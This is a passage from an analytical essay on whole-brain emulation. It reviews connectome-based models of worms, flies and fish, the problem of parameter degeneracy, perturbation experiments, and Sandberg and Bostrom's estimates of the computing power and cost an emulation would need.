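Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, argued in 2021 that the worm needed an institute to bring together all the necessary specialists, because no single laboratory had them. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating every neuron to learn how each one turns inputs into outputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that such electrical measurements were missing, but this turned out to be a much bigger obstacle than they suggested. The worm's history is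 good evidence that a wiring diagram alone isn't enough to emulate the worm, but weak evidence against emulation in general, since nobody has yet built a worm model from a full set of measured neurons.

### A fly's feeding circuit

Shiu and colleagues used the fly connectome to determine which neurons connect and through how many synapses. They classified each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory using existing software predictions of its transmitter, which were based on the appearance of its synapses. They gave every neuron the same electrical constants, taken from earlier fly research.

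In the model, a neuron's voltage *v* and its incoming signal *g* change according to

T dv/dt = g − (v − V<sub>0</sub>),  τ dg/dt = −g,

where the resting voltage V<sub>0</sub> is −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When one neuron fires, *g* in the next neuron jumps by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them, upwards for excitation and downwards for inhibition. A neuron fires if its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, then resets. Because *g* fades faster than *v* can respond, a single spike has to arrive through about 160 synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire. Weaker connections work only if several spikes arrive close together.

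The 0.275 is the one number that Shiu and colleagues fitted. They chose it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would produce about 80% of the maximum firing in MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis. The model's response to sugar in MN9 is therefore not a prediction. But the specific wiring does matter to it. When they shuffled the connection weights at random, sugar neurons activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation using the real weights. (The comparison slightly favours the real wiring, because they had tuned the synapse strength on it.)

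Their largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. They activated each type in the model to see whether MN9 fired, then used light to activate the same type in living flies to see whether the proboscis extended. The model's MN9 fired for 11 types, and 10 of these made living flies extend the proboscis. Of the other 95 types, 4 also made living flies extend it.

That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%. But always predicting "no effect" would have been right 87% of the time, because most neurons have no effect on the proboscis. A fairer measure is how many of the 14 effective types the model found. It found 10, with one false alarm, whereas choosing 11 types at random would have found one or two.

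Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could check were correct. Without the large test, the figure is 84%, or about 49 of the remaining 58. Some of those 58 concern results that scientists already knew when they built the model.

Two of the predictions were riskier. Earlier research had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model these neurons inhibited MN9, though not enough to overcome a strong sugar signal. When the team activated them in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar water but still drank strong sugar water. The other prediction concerned two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna, one with 103 synapses onto a neuron that triggers grooming and the other with 78. Someone who only counted synapses would probably have expected both groups to activate the grooming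 neuron, but in the model only the group with 103 did so strongly. Recordings from flies showed the same difference.

In the model, no neuron fires unless it receives input, so inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing. In a real brain, many neurons are active all the time, and releasing one from inhibition can start a behaviour. This may be why the model missed the role of a cell type called Phantom, which seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also missed the role of a type called Usnea, which may act through neuropeptides. The model also assumes that glutamate always inhibits neurons. When the team made it excite them instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false alarm rate in the large test rose from 1% to 16%.

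With no input, the whole model brain falls silent, unlike a living fly's brain. It therefore doesn't meet even Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion 3, a functional emulation that shows the brain's normal range of basic activity. It also can't learn. But it does show that wiring and a rough guess at whether each synapse excites or inhibits are enough to predict a good deal about short paths from sensation to movement.

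### A fly's motion vision

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used a computer to search for electrical properties of neurons that would make their model circuit detect motion, instead of taking those properties from other studies. The model covers 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system. This part repeats the same small circuit in hundreds of columns, so they pieced together one local wiring plan from two sets of images and copied it across 721 columns.

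The connectome supplied the connections and the number of synapses in each, and data on gene activity indicated whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. That left 734 unknown numbers: a response speed and a resting voltage for each cell type, and a synapse strength for each pair of connected types. Without the connectome, there would have been more than a million. Lappalainen and colleagues used standard deep learning methods to train the network to estimate the direction and speed of movement in film clips. A second network read out the answer from the neurons' activity at only one instant, so it could not detect motion by itself.

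The researchers never trained the model on recordings of neurons, so they could use recordings to test it. They trained 50 versions from different starting points and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. For 32 cell types, scientists already knew whether the cell responds more to light or to darkness. The typical answer among the ten models was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also correctly distinguished the fly's two well-known families of motion detectors, T4 and T5, from the cells that feed them. One clear error was in the Tm4 cell, whose simulated response to brief flashes was wrong.

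Lappalainen and colleagues tested what this success depended on by removing the training and the detailed wiring in turn. With the real wiring but random values for the 734 unknowns, the model still predicted preferences for light or darkness well, but it predicted sensitivity to direction badly. When trained with only a coarse map of which cell types connect, it predicted both poorly. So the wiring and the signs of its connections largely account for the preferences for light or darkness, while the motion detectors also needed the training.

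Even both together did not determine every cell's preferred direction of motion. In some of the 50 versions, a particular T4 cell preferred upward motion, as in real flies, while in others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The upward group had the lowest average error on the film clips, but its error was less than half a per cent lower than the downward group's.

Knowing what the circuit was for also helped the team. Biologists have studied motion detection in flies for decades, but nobody could specify a training task for most parts of a human brain with the same confidence. The 26 studies were also already in print, so they could have influenced how the researchers built the model. The researchers suggested that several less familiar cell types, including TmY3, may also detect motion. This is a cleaner test because those cells' sensitivity to motion was still unknown.

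Cowley and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach and did not build the connectome into their network. They trained it only on behaviour, using the courtship of 459 pairs of flies, after silencing one of 23 types of visual neuron in many of the males. Zanichelli and colleagues nevertheless report a 35% correlation between the network's internal units and recordings from the matching neurons.

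### Forecasting a fish's brain

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so a microscope can record most of the brain at once. In *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) used a six-day-old fish with a gene that makes its neurons glow when active. They held its head still and showed it nine kinds of visual scene that changed when it tried to swim. Over about two hours, they recorded 71,721 neurons at a little more than one image per second.

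The organisers turned the recording into a public forecasting contest. A competitor's program receives the activity from either 4 or 256 consecutive images and must forecast every neuron's activity in the next 32 images, which cover about half a minute. The score is the mean absolute error. If a neuron's recorded activity is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.3, the error is 0.2, and the organisers average these errors over all neurons and starting times. They reserve part of the recording for the final test, including all the data from one of the nine scenes.

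A program is of interest only if it beats two simple methods. One predicts that each neuron will continue at its recent average, and the other predicts its usual response to whatever the fish is seeing. The programs that Lueckmann and colleagues tried generally beat both but left plenty of room for improvement. The best overall worked directly from the three-dimensional video. Those that worked from a separate activity trace for each neuron seemed to make little use of the other neurons' activity, although an emulation has to reproduce neurons' effects on one another.

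The contest measures how predictable the brain is, and a program can win without resembling a brain. The score also weights every neuron equally, so a program could do well by correctly predicting thousands of quiet neurons while missing the few that start a turn.

It may become more relevant to emulation when the fish's wiring is available. After the recording, the team preserved the same brain and imaged it with an electron microscope, and specialists are now correcting errors in the tracing of its neurons. No one has previously paired a whole-brain recording with a whole-brain connectome in a vertebrate. Once competitors have the wiring, they can test whether it improves their forecasts. If it doesn't, the recording's low imaging rate may be part of the reason, because a neuron can fire many times between consecutive images in the recording.

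Forecasting may also need far more data. Simeon and colleagues trained similar programs on recordings from 284 worms and could forecast about 20 seconds of activity. They estimated that extending the forecast from about 20 time steps to 180 would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Other fish models cover smaller circuits. Vishwanathan and colleagues used the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem to predict how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, and the predictions matched recordings from 20 other fish. Liu and colleagues built a simulated fish, simZFish, and a swimming robot, both of which use sight to hold their position in a current. They based simZFish's simplified network on recordings of neurons and behaviour, so its success depends little on a connectome.

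### Flies with bodies

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected a fly brain emulation to a virtual body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, who called this the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. In the company's video, a simulated fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl.

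Eon's brain is the model by Shiu and colleagues, and Philip Shiu now works for the company. The body is NeuroMechFly, which engineers in Lausanne built from X-ray scans of a real fly. The new part is the link between them, which has to turn events in the simulated world into spikes in sensory neurons, and turn spikes in the brain's output neurons into movement. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, Eon had published the code for the brain but not for this link. (Futurism also gives the brain model's accuracy as 95%, which is the figure for the large test and not the 91% for all predictions.)

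The link matters because a fly controls its legs largely through its nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, and the FlyWire map covers only the brain. Something other than that connectome must therefore control each joint. NeuroMechFly includes its own methods for walking and grooming. If Eon used them, the brain model may have chosen when the fly groomed while ready-made software moved its legs. That would still be interesting, but a much smaller achievement than copying the whole path from sensation to movement. Eon could test how much the brain model contributes by shuffling its connections and running the same scene again. If the fly still found the bowl and drank, the connectome would not explain its behavior.

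Lifelike movement is not enough to show that a copied brain is in control. In 2025, Vaxenburg and colleagues built a virtual fly with 67 body segments and trained an artificial neural network to operate it by reward and by imitation of real flies. It walks, makes rapid turns in flight and steers through winding trenches without using a connectome. In one task, the 2024 version of NeuroMechFly follows another fly using a connectome-based model of motion vision by Lappalainen and colleagues, so the connectome helps it to see but doesn't control its legs.

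The difference became harder to follow in September 2026, after the research centre Janelia, with help from Google, released a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that it has more than 166,000 neurons and describes programmers using it to play the video games Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the source code behind such demonstrations. He concluded that most of those he could check did not show a full loop from sensation to movement, and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". The maker of one demonstration, in which a fly plays a rhythm game, said that it was overtrained on a single song and did not work on others.

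The new connectome includes the nerve cord that FlyWire lacks. In principle, a team could now use one animal's wiring to model the whole route from its senses to the nerves that move its legs.

### No common test

Zanichelli and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the field "lacks standardized evaluation criteria". They wanted models tested on behaviour in a body and responses to controlled perturbations, as well as on predicting activity. Their conclusion seems right, because the teams measured success too differently for anyone to compare an error of 0.076 in a worm's correlations with 91% correct predictions for a fly or 32 correct cell types out of 32.

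The projects don't even test the same claim.

| Project | Claim it tests | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm | Feasibility of simulating a whole worm from available data | Crawling that doesn't resemble a real worm's |
| BAAIWorm | Feasibility of a detailed worm model that responds to its surroundings | No zigzag path towards the attractive chemical |
| Shiu and colleagues | Sufficiency of wiring and signs for predicting simple circuits | Predictions no better than shuffled wiring or always guessing "no effect" |
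| Lappalainen and colleagues | Sufficiency of wiring plus a known task for predicting cell responses | Equally good predictions without the detailed wiring or the training |
| Lueckmann and colleagues | Predictability of a fish's brain activity, which is not a claim about either route | Forecasts no better than a neuron's recent average |
| Eon Systems | Feasibility of a copied fly brain controlling a body | The same behaviour from shuffled wiring |

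None of these projects tests a claim about order or date, although Eon said it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

The 106 cell types that Shiu and colleagues activated could be the start of a common test for fly models. Anyone with a fly model could activate the same types in it and compare the results with the living flies' responses. Because those responses are public, a team could tune its model to match them, deliberately or not. A fair test would need new cell types and a laboratory that kept the flies' responses secret until every team had submitted its predictions.

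## Whether wiring and recordings reveal how a brain works

A model can fit recordings of a brain and still work differently from the brain, because models with different internal settings might fit the same recordings. This is a problem for both routes, since emulation researchers have to infer whatever a scan doesn't show, and designers of neuromorphic AI have to work out the brain's principles from data that may fit several different principles.

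### Neuroscience on a microchip

Methods for studying the brain are hard to judge because nobody knows the right answers. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried some popular methods on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and Atari's games console used a close variant. Another team had already photographed the silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, and a simulator based on this map could run the original Atari games. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three of the games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

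Neuroscientists often learn what a brain region does by studying what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording tried this on a chip by forcing each transistor on, one at a time, and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. They found 1,560 transistors that stopped all three games, 200 that stopped two and 186 that stopped only one. Those 186 belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that have nothing to do with any particular game, so the result would probably not carry over to a fourth game. Somebody who knew nothing about computers might still conclude that some of them are specifically for Donkey Kong.

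The recordings were misleading too. A few transistors switched most often when the latest pixel on the screen had a particular brightness, much as some neurons respond most to a particular sight. Jonas and Kording showed five examples, none of which was directly involved in setting the brightness. When they averaged activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms that looked like brain waves but were only by-products of the computation. They also tested statistically which regions influence which. The test detected some real influences, missed another and reported one that didn't exist.

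Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real features of the design, but discovering them would not explain how the chip adds two numbers.

Jonas and Kording warned against generalising too readily from a processor to a brain. They also noted that damaging transistors would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was carrying out. But the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, because it has one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer modules, and they had complete data on it. If a method gives misleading results under those conditions, neuroscientists need some other reason to trust it on brains.

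The study is more encouraging for emulation. A wiring map and a description of what a transistor does were enough to run the games, without any analysis of what each part was for. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped the same would be true of brains. But engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, while nobody has measured most of the human brain's hundreds of types of neuron well enough to write such a description.

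### Different circuits with the same activity

If modellers can't measure a neuron's properties, they can adjust the model until its activity looks right, but many different settings may produce that activity. A standard example is the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons in crabs and lobsters that fire in turn in a repeating rhythm. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed that models of this circuit with very different parameters could produce similar activity. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a more recent set of simulated pyloric circuits, which all fire in the same order with similar timing, though 7 of their 15 parameters vary across more than 94% of the range the modellers allowed.

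A circuit with two unknowns is enough to show how this happens. Suppose a group of neurons receives a steady drive *b* from elsewhere and also excites itself through feedback of strength *w*, which is less than 1. Its firing rate *r* settles where

r = b + wr, so r = b / (1 − w).

If a recording shows a steady 10 spikes per second, any combination of w and b that satisfies b = 10(1 − w) fits it perfectly.

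| Drive *b* | Feedback *w* | Recorded rate | Rate if the drive rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 10 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 20 |

With no feedback, the group passes on its input, but with feedback of 0.9 it produces nine-tenths of its own activity. If the drive stopped, that activity would take about ten times longer to fade than without feedback, so the group could act as a brief memory. An engineer looking for principles to borrow couldn't tell from the recording whether the group was a relay or a memory. Increasing the drive slightly would distinguish the four circuits at once, but recording for longer at the same drive would not help.

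Real circuits have many more unknowns. Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012), in *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*, studied a model of two neurons that help time a leech's heartbeat. They varied eight parameters in every combination, which gave about 10.3 million versions of the pair, and sorted these by activity into ten groups, averaging about a million versions each. Precise timings would narrow the choice, but even an exact record of when a neuron fires seldom reveals which mix of ion channels produced the spikes, according to *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times*. An emulation at level 5 would have to represent those channels.

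### Known wiring and unknown neurons

A connectome rules out many possibilities for how a brain works. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much uncertainty remains when modellers know the wiring but not the properties of individual neurons. They used pairs of artificial networks, with a teacher standing in for a brain and a student standing in for a model of it. The student had the teacher's exact wiring but was not given the properties of the teacher's neurons, such as how strongly each one responded to its input. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it could predict the activity of the rest. Two of the teachers used real wiring from flies, one from a larva's movement circuit and the other from the circuit that tracks which way an adult is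 facing.

A longer account of the work, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that wiring alone often does not determine a network's activity, even if the network performs a specific task. The fly vision model described earlier had the same problem, because some of its trained versions predicted different preferred directions of motion for the same cell.

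Once it had recordings from a small number of neurons, the student predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance, whereas students that weren't given the wiring failed. The number of recorded neurons needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it) rather than the size of the network. For example, a network of 100,000 neurons that only produces mixtures of five patterns should need about as many recordings as a network of 1,000 neurons that does the same. The theory also estimates which neurons would be most useful to record.

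This result favors emulation, because nobody could record every neuron in a human brain. But it may not carry over fully to real brains. The student and teacher were the same kind of network, so some setting of the student's parameters was certain to match the teacher. A model of a real brain may have no correct setting if it leaves out something important. Activity during a single task may also combine only a few patterns, while everything a person can do presumably involves far more, and nobody knows how many. An emulation would also have to meet a much higher standard than "well above chance."

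### Signals that bypass the wiring

A model based on a wiring map will also go wrong if neurons affect one another in ways the map doesn't show. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, looked for such effects in living worms. They engineered the worms so that a pulse of light could activate one neuron while a microscope recorded the others. Using 113 worms, they measured responses in 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the worm's head.

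About 6% of the pairs passed a strict test for a reliable response. Directly connected pairs were more likely to pass, but many of them passed an equally strict test for no response, and some neurons responded strongly to others that had no direct connection to them. Many pairs passed neither test, so 6% is a minimum.

Randi and colleagues then simulated the same experiment with a model based on the worm's wiring, using gene activity to estimate whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs of neurons with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But across all pairs, the model's R² was below zero, so predicting the average response every time would have been more accurate. When the team had a computer choose the best strength and sign for every connection in the map, without adding new ones, the fit improved but was still poor.

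Signals that travel outside synapses, such as the worm's neuropeptides, explain part of the mismatch between the wiring and the responses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can't release these signals normally, and the responses agreed somewhat better with the wiring. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections. When the researchers activated it in normal worms, three types of neuron responded strongly, although the model had predicted no response. In the mutants, those responses were weaker or absent. The researchers also found 53 pairs of neurons that appear to communicate only through these signals.

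The worms in these experiments were not quite normal, crawling at less than a fifth of the usual speed, and the researchers held them still during recording. Some of the wiring model's errors may also have come from its assumptions about the timing of signals. These problems are less likely to explain the RID result, which depends mainly on the difference between worms with and without the mutation. Neuropeptides may matter less in larger brains, where they have further to drift, though Randi and colleagues note that mammals have them too.

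The worm results are compatible with the success of the fly feeding model, which mostly had to predict short paths from taste to movement.

### Wiring and responses in the mouse

Nobody has stimulated a mouse's neurons one by one on this scale. The best evidence from mammals comes from the MICrONS project, which recorded neurons in a living mouse and then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which covers about a cubic millimetre and includes the responses of roughly 76,000 excitatory neurons while the mouse watched videos.

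Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used these data to test whether neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect. They started with 148 neurons whose axons, or outgoing fibres, people had checked by hand. For each one, they compared the neurons it connected to with neurons that came within five thousandths of a millimetre of its axon but formed no synapse with it. The unconnected neurons are a good comparison because they had an opportunity to connect.

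The connected neurons responded more similarly than unconnected ones, both within and between visual areas. For most of the connections studied, similarity in what the neurons responded to, such as a particular pattern, mattered, but similarity in where it appeared in the mouse's field of view did not. Neurons that received input from the same cell also responded more like each other than the tendency of similar neurons to connect would alone predict.

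These are statistical tendencies, and some are very weak. Neurons with more similar responses had larger synapses between them, but the correlation was only 0.032, so similarity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in synapse size. The size of one synapse is therefore almost useless for predicting how alike the two neurons' responses are. The data also come from one mouse. But Ding and colleagues probably underestimated the tendency of similar neurons to connect, because incomplete tracing would have led them to count some connected pairs as unconnected.

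Ding and colleagues then trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images. It too developed connections mainly between similar units, and cutting those connections hurt its performance more than cutting random connections of the same strength. The pattern therefore seems useful, but it doesn't show which learning rule the brain uses. They consider the mouse data consistent with Hebbian learning, in which neurons that are active together strengthen their connection. Their artificial network instead learned by gradient descent, which changes connections to reduce an error. Since both methods can produce the pattern, an engineer who finds it in a brain still doesn't know which to copy.

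Artificial networks that perform a task about equally well can also solve it in very different ways. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, which trained 3,400 networks on four tasks relevant to neuroscience. More complex tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their connection strengths less alike. If brains behave the same way, researchers may find shared principles in patterns of activity even when individual connection strengths are a poor guide.

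### Perturbation and molecular labels

It may still be possible to identify the right model. In the two-parameter example, a slight increase in drive distinguished circuits that had looked the same, and real experiments can work similarly. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of a network of rhythmic neurons in which injecting current shifts the timing of the rhythm, which reveals how strongly individual cells are connected.

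The worm experiments support the case for perturbation. Randi and colleagues used their map of measured responses to predict how neurons' activity would be correlated in worms that nobody was stimulating, and it did better than models based on wiring. Its best result is slightly inflated, because the six neurons used as the source of the simulated activity were chosen for working best. Modellers have also begun to check their models against the measured responses. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* compares the effects of stimulating simulated neurons one at a time with the results from living worms.

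Perturbing a circuit can also show which biological details a model needs. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares standard artificial networks with networks that have spiking neurons and separate excitatory and inhibitory cells. Some of these features improved predictions of how a circuit responds to perturbation, both in simulated data and in data from living mice. Such an improvement is a better reason to include a detail than a slightly closer fit to recordings of undisturbed circuits.

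But the number of perturbation experiments grows quickly. In a worm with 300 neurons, stimulating each neuron once takes 300 experiments, and stimulating every pair takes 44,850. Randi and colleagues think researchers will need to stimulate several neurons together to find out how their effects combine. Theory may reduce the work. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* tests a theory on about 4,500 generated networks that approximately reproduced the same set of responses. The theory accurately predicted which combinations of connection strengths those responses would determine and which they would leave partly free.

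The usual plan for emulation is to scan a preserved brain. Researchers can't stimulate its dead neurons to see how they respond, so they would have to perturb living tissue from other brains, work out how each type of neuron behaves, and then recognise those types in the scan.

Molecular labels could help with that last step by showing which transmitters and receptors each neuron has. For the worm, *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) mapped peptide signalling, and *A neurotransmitter atlas of C. elegans males and hermaphrodites* (Wang, Vidal and colleagues, 2024) covered neurotransmitters. Such data can reveal connections that a wiring map misses. In most of the 53 neuron pairs that seemed to communicate without synapses, the first neuron makes a peptide that fits a receptor on the second.

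However, labels show which signals are possible, not which have the most effect. The worm neuron AFD excites its neighbour AIY by releasing a peptide, but it also has the machinery to inhibit AIY using glutamate, so a modeller might reasonably mark the connection as inhibitory. Labels would therefore be most useful alongside perturbation experiments that show which signal has the most effect.

### Whether the parameters have to be unique

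A supporter of emulation can reply that a copy doesn't need the original's exact parameters as long as it behaves correctly. Animals of the same species have different wiring and still behave like members of that species. If a million combinations of parameters would all produce a normal mouse, an emulation project needs to find only one.

This is a good reply if the model also behaves correctly outside the conditions used to fit it. All four circuits in the table are equally good while the drive stays the same. When the drive rises by one unit, the group with no feedback fires 11 times a second and the group with the strongest feedback fires 20 times. A brain's inputs change constantly, so a model fitted to a narrow set of recordings could fail when the emulated brain is tired, frightened or learning something new. Modellers can ignore a parameter only if changing it makes no important difference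 in any situation the emulation has to handle.

The reply is weaker for a copy of a particular person. Two sets of synapse strengths might both produce a normal human being while storing different memories, so the copy would need that person's set, or one very close to it, although human-level machine intelligence would not.

A similar reply can defend neuromorphic AI. If an engineer misreads the data and builds a machine on a principle the brain doesn't use, the machine may still work, and it could reach human level as well as any other machine. But its success would not support the claim that the brain's principles are sufficient for human-level intelligence, because the engineer would not have used them.

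## Brain-scale simulations and neuromorphic computers

Computers can already simulate networks with as many neurons as a human brain. The largest recent simulations have 86 billion very simple neurons and don't learn. Their connections come from statistics rather than a map of a real brain's synapses. These simulations are good tests of whether a computer could run an emulation, but they provide little evidence about whether the emulation would work.

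### How much computing an emulation needs

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power for most levels of emulation by multiplying the number of items the model updates, the number of operations per update, and the number of updates per simulated second. At level 3, for example, 10<sup>13</sup> connections with one operation per update and 100 updates a second need 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

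| Level | Items to update | Operations per update | Updates per second | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10<sup>13</sup> connections | 1 | 10<sup>2</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 4 | 10<sup>15</sup> connections | 10 | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 5 | 10<sup>15</sup> compartments | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 6 | 10<sup>18</sup> concentrations | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
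| 7 | 10<sup>19</sup> concentrations | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 8 | 10<sup>20</sup> protein states | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 9 | 10<sup>21</sup> states and locations | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 10 | 10<sup>25</sup> molecules | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> |

The published total for level 4 is 10<sup>18</sup>, but its factors multiply to 10<sup>19</sup>. Sandberg and Bostrom used the incorrect, smaller figure to work out their dates.

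For level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom list 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, but they multiply this by the number of steps per second, and each step lasts only a tenth of a millisecond. If the label is right, the total should be 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, not 10<sup>22</sup>. A 2006 simulation by Djurfeldt and colleagues gives a rough check. It had 22 million neurons, with six compartments each, and 11 billion synapses in all. Simulating one second of activity took 5,942 seconds on a machine with a nominal capacity of 11.5 trillion operations per second, or about 6 million operations per synapse per simulated second. Sandberg and Bostrom assume roughly one compartment per synapse, and their published total implies 10 million operations for each. So 10<sup>22</sup> looks about right for software as people write it in practice.

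### What a million dollars buys

On their faster trend, Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy enough computing for level 4 in 2019 and for level 5 in 2033. These dates don't follow from their own formula, which starts at about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second for a million dollars in 2008 and grows tenfold every 3.7 years. Level 4 needs 10<sup>18</sup>, which takes five tenfold increases, or 18.5 years, so its date should be 2026. The same calculation gives 2041 for level 5. The published dates are right for a machine that costs $100 million, roughly the price of the supercomputer they used to calibrate the formula. The dates on their slower trend, 2042 and 2068, do fit a million dollars.

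Both trends can be checked against figures from Zanichelli and colleagues. They report that the American supercomputer El Capitan performs 1.74 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, and they estimate that a typical supercomputer costs $600 million. If El Capitan cost about that much, a million dollars bought roughly 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 2024. The faster trend predicts about 75 times as much for that year, while the slower one predicts a little over a third as much. The slower trend's prediction is therefore much closer, and a million dollars still buys less than 1/300 of the computing power needed for level 4.

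At El Capitan's assumed price, 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second would cost about $340 million, and the corrected level 4 total of 10<sup>19</sup> would cost about $3.4 billion. Governments and large companies could afford either. Level 5 would cost $3.4 trillion. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, a human emulation should be possible before mid-century. On their slower trend, a billion dollars would buy the necessary computing in about 2049, which barely meets that date.

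These prices are for high-precision arithmetic. AI chips can do many more operations with 16-bit numbers, which may be precise enough for something as noisy as a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical speed of xAI's 100,000-chip Colossus cluster at 10<sup>20</sup> such operations per second, which is more than level 4 needs on either figure.

### From a cat to a human

In 2009 IBM researchers announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons running on 147,456 processors. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a survey of earlier simulations, lists it with 0.887 trillion synapses. The decimal point is probably misplaced, because the title of IBM's own paper, as cited in *CORTEX* (2024), gives the number as 10<sup>13</sup>, or 10 trillion. When its neurons fired an average of once per second, the simulation ran 643 times slower than real time, and the slowdown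 grew in proportion to the firing rate. At an average of five spikes per second, simulating one second of activity would have taken nearly an hour.

Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, objected publicly that the comparison with a cat was misleading, because IBM's simulated neurons were single points with almost none of a real cell's biology. He was right that matching a cat's number of neurons doesn't produce a cat's brain, but in his objection he didn't establish how much more biological detail would be enough.

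Markram's project simulated fewer neurons in more detail. By 2008 it was modelling a cortical column with about 10,000 neurons of realistic shape and 100 million synapses. In 2015 Markram and colleagues published a reconstruction of about a third of a cubic millimetre of young rat's cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Without a connectome of the tissue, they placed digital copies of neurons in the volume and used general rules to decide which nearby branches would form synapses. They reported that the model reproduced a range of laboratory results without being tuned to match them. Reproducing such results is a better test than counting neurons, but they concerned only the activity of a small piece of cortex, with no body to control and no task to perform.

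Markram was also the first leader of the European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023. He had promoted it as a way to simulate the entire human brain, but it ended without doing so. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, the journalist Tangermann says it "fell largely flat" despite considerable government funding, which is fair by the standard of Markram's original ambition. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the project's aim as building digital infrastructure for neuroscience, and it did better by that standard. It supported simulation software and brain-like hardware that other researchers use, and it left behind EBRAINS, the platform that reported the anaesthesia model described earlier.

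Lu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, then built a human-scale model. They scanned one of the authors with MRI, which can't detect individual neurons or synapses. They divided the brain into nearly 24,000 small blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They used a scan of the fibres between regions to estimate how likely each pair of blocks was to connect, but such a scan doesn't show which direction signals travel. The network had 86 billion point neurons and ran on 14,012 graphics processors. Simulating one second of activity took between 65 and 119 seconds, depending on how often the neurons fired.

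The Fudan team adjusted the strength of the model's synapses until its simulated blood-oxygen signals resembled the author's. The simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93 when the author was at rest, but this mainly measures how well the fitting worked, because the team had used the same real signals to set the strengths.

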